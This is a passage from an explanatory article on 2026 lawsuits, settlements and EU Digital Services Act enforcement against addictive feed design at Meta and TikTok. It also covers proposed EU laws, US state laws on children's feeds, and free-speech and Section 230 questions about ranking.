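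The state had also wanted changes to Meta's recommendation systems. The judge reportedly ordered Meta to pay for the damage but declined to order those changes because of possible conflicts with Section 230 and the First Amendment. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) adds that Meta planned to appeal.

A larger trial opened in federal court in Oakland, California, in August. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of deliberately designing features that addict children and of concealing this. The head of Instagram had begun to testify when the parties announced a settlement on 26 August, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Meta agreed to pay 47 states about $17 billion, roughly one month of its 2025 revenue. Under the proposed terms, it will put a hard cap on children's daily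 use, stop push notifications during school hours, strengthen age checks and limit the display of "like" counts.

A cap on use addresses the self-control problem directly and is harder to ignore than a reminder. But none of the terms Ortutay lists would change what the feed is trained to maximise. The case was settled, so the jury never decided whether the states were right.

The largest American order by far came from a separate New Mexico case about misleading Facebook users on privacy, misinformation and hate speech. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that on 21 October a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. The jury had counted 43,899,720 violations, so the order comes to about $570 per violation. Penalties for deception give companies a strong reason to be honest about their products, but a company could comply by admitting that its feed is hard to leave,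 without changing the feed.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates the design more directly. Article 27 requires all but the smallest platforms to explain in plain language, in their terms and conditions, the main parameters that determine what they recommend and why some matter more than others. It does not require them to publish the formula, so a platform could probably comply by saying that replies count for more than likes, without revealing that it counts one reply as much as ten likes.

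Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one feed option that isn't based on profiling, but companies can make that option inconvenient to use. Facebook and Instagram, for example, kept returning people to the profiled feed. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users make a lasting choice.

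Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices already covered by older consumer and data protection law.

The European Commission has mostly relied on Articles 34 and 35 instead. These require the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, including risks from their recommenders, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them. The Commission has used these articles against TikTok and Meta.

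| Date in 2026 | Platform | Complaint | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender |
| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | Addictive design | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and make the recommender less engagement-oriented |
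| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos | Recommend by what users say they want rather than by signals such as viewing time |

These findings are preliminary. The companies can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

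The two addictive-design cases rely on some of the warning signs discussed earlier. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission criticises TikTok for disregarding how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. It also says that TikTok's time limits are too easy to dismiss, and makes the same complaint about Meta's in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026).

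The November case examines the ranking itself most closely. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos, deliberately choosing ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, as Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*. Watching hundreds of dieting videos in a row may be harmful even if a single one is not. The Commission says that TikTok's methods for varying the feed are ineffective and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

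TikTok's risk report gives outsiders little help in checking this. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) points out that the report supports its risk rating with figures on videos removed for breaking the rules. Most videos in a rabbit hole don't break the rules, so these figures can't show whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same sad theme. To find that out, TikTok would have to count the sequences of videos people actually see.

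The investigation has also raised a hard question about withholding safety changes from some users for a test. Martin describes an internal TikTok review concerning Chase Nasca, who was 16 when he died by suicide in 2022. His feed had shown him one video after another about sadness and suicide. He was in a comparison group of about 10% of users from whom TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent this kind of repetition. Nobody can tell from this whether the changes would have saved him. Long comparisons with an old design are very useful for judging a ranking, but they are hard to justify when the new design contains a safety measure for children.

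Some lawyers doubt that the Commission can demand so much. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the legal basis of the Meta findings is contestable and that their purpose is better understood as strategic and symbolic. The Act's articles don't mention autoplay or infinite scroll, so the Commission has to argue that a general duty to reduce risk requires turning them off. In the Commission's favour, the preamble names interface design that may stimulate "behavioural addictions" as a source of risk.

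### New European proposals

Two proposed EU laws would make the duties more explicit. Both use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, which *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes as a first for EU legislation. The KIDS Act, proposed in September, would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to every business that deals with consumers online. The extended ban could cover a companion app that pressures people when they say goodbye, if regulators treat the chatbot's replies as part of its interface.

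The word "solely" leaves a large gap in the KIDS Act. In the earlier example, the road tax post outscored the puncture guide 43.5 to 29.5. Suppose the platform adds a predicted survey answer with a weight of 1, and the prediction is 0.9 for the guide and 0.2 for the road tax post. The road tax post still wins, 43.7 to 30.4, though the platform no longer relies solely on engagement. A useful rule would have to specify how much the other signals must affect the ranking, or include a test of what children end up seeing.

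Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Digital Fairness Act leaves too much of the work to users. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the proposal's article on personalised advertising doesn't contain one. To stop a bookmaker from sending a customer a free bet after their team loses, a regulator would have to rely on broader rules about manipulation and unfair practices.

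### American state laws on children's feeds

California and New York both passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent agrees. The laws define these feeds mainly by personalisation rather than by how compulsive they are. With some exceptions, a feed counts as addictive if it selects or ranks posts using data about the user or the user's device. The laws could therefore cover a reading app that personalised its suggestions purely for a pupil's benefit, but would not cover a list of the day's most gripping videos that was the same for everyone.

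Courts have treated such laws unevenly. In September 2024 a federal judge blocked a Utah law that would have turned off autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications on minors' accounts, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. A year later, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand for the time being. It held that the industry group NetChoice had not shown the restriction on feeds to be unconstitutional in general, partly because the answer may depend on how each company's algorithm works. The court did block a rule requiring platforms to hide like counts from minors by default. Meta later accepted limits on like counts in its settlement with the states, which shows that states can obtain through a settlement what they may be unable to impose by law.

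### Is a ranking protected speech?

The companies' main constitutional argument is that ordering posts is an editorial judgement, like choosing a newspaper's front page. The US Supreme Court gave this view considerable support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) by saying that platforms engage in expression when they compile and order other people's posts according to their own standards. A platform's choice of ranking weights fits that description fairly well.

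The same decision did not decide how to treat a feed that responds only to how users behave. A company that promotes gardening videos and angry videos equally, as long as people watch them for the same amount of time, is hardly expressing a view about either. Most real feeds combine predicted engagement with rules against violence, spam and abuse.

A restriction on speech can also be lawful if it is narrow enough, and some remedies barely affect what a platform expresses. For example, a rule that autoplay must be off at midnight applies regardless of what the videos are about. The Commission's rabbit-hole case would be much harder to bring in the United States, because it concerns lawful videos that a regulator considers harmful for their subject as well as their repetition.

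### Does liability for design evade Section 230?

Critics of the Los Angeles verdict can point out that nobody would scroll for hours through dull videos. If infinite scroll does harm only when the posts are absorbing, a claim about the feature is really a claim about the posts, and lawyers have found a way around a law that Congress passed to protect online publishing. The danger is that platforms will respond by removing lawful posts that might upset someone.

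This objection is a good one against claims about ranking, where the design consists of choosing posts, but it is weaker against claims about other features. A notification can wake a child at two in the morning regardless of its content. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, because their claim concerned Snap's own product rather than anything a user had posted.

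Appeals courts have disagreed about whether Section 230 protects ranking. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), one court reasoned that if recommendations are the platform's own expression, as *Moody* suggests, Section 230 doesn't cover them, since it protects only against liability for other people's content. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another court treated arranging posts as part of ordinary publishing and dismissed the claim. Companies can invoke both the First Amendment and Section 230 without contradicting themselves, because a newspaper's choice of letters is its own editorial judgement even though readers wrote the letters. But the more a platform stresses that its ranking is its own speech, the easier it is to argue that the platform should be liable for that ranking.

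### Is "addiction" the right word?

The standard diagnostic manuals don't list social media addiction as a disorder, and heavy use can be a habit, a pleasure or a response to loneliness. The Commission's statement that infinite scroll shifts the brain into "autopilot mode" implies more certainty than the evidence allows. Calling every heavy user an addict could lead regulators to restrict people who are content with how they spend their time.

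The legal cases don't depend on a diagnosis of addiction. A negligence claim requires harm to a particular person, and the European duties cover risks to wellbeing in general. A regulator could drop the word "addiction" and rely on the kind of evidence in the screen-time experiment, where people paid for limits on their own use. Use that people try to reduce and can't is easier to measure than addiction and doesn't require a judgement about anyone's brain.

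### Whether a chronological option answers the complaint

European law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling, and some US state laws push children's feeds in the same direction. The easiest such feed for platforms to offer is usually a chronological list of posts from accounts the user follows, which addresses some complaints about engagement-based design better than others.

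A chronological feed does some good if the complaint is that people spend too long on the app, since Meta's 2020 experiment found that it reduced time on both Facebook and Instagram. But the law has removed only one way of holding people's attention, and the company still has a reason to use the others. It can send more notifications, play each video automatically and encourage people to follow accounts that post every hour.

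Switching off profiling more directly addresses the complaint that the system exploits what it knows about a person. Ben's app could no longer learn that he watches betting tips after defeats. He might still see tips at those times, because tipsters he follows also know when the match ended, but the platform would not be targeting him.

A right to switch also helps only those who use it. Few people change their settings, so Europe's option will probably reach fewer users than the American laws, which make the restricted feed the default for children. But those defaults remove useful personalisation along with the harmful kind, and there are better designs than a chronological feed.

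The Commission's demand that TikTok rely on what users say they want comes closer to changing the recommender's objective. To enforce it, a regulator would need to see TikTok's launch tests and staff targets as well as its ranking formula, because the tests or targets could push the feed back towards engagement.
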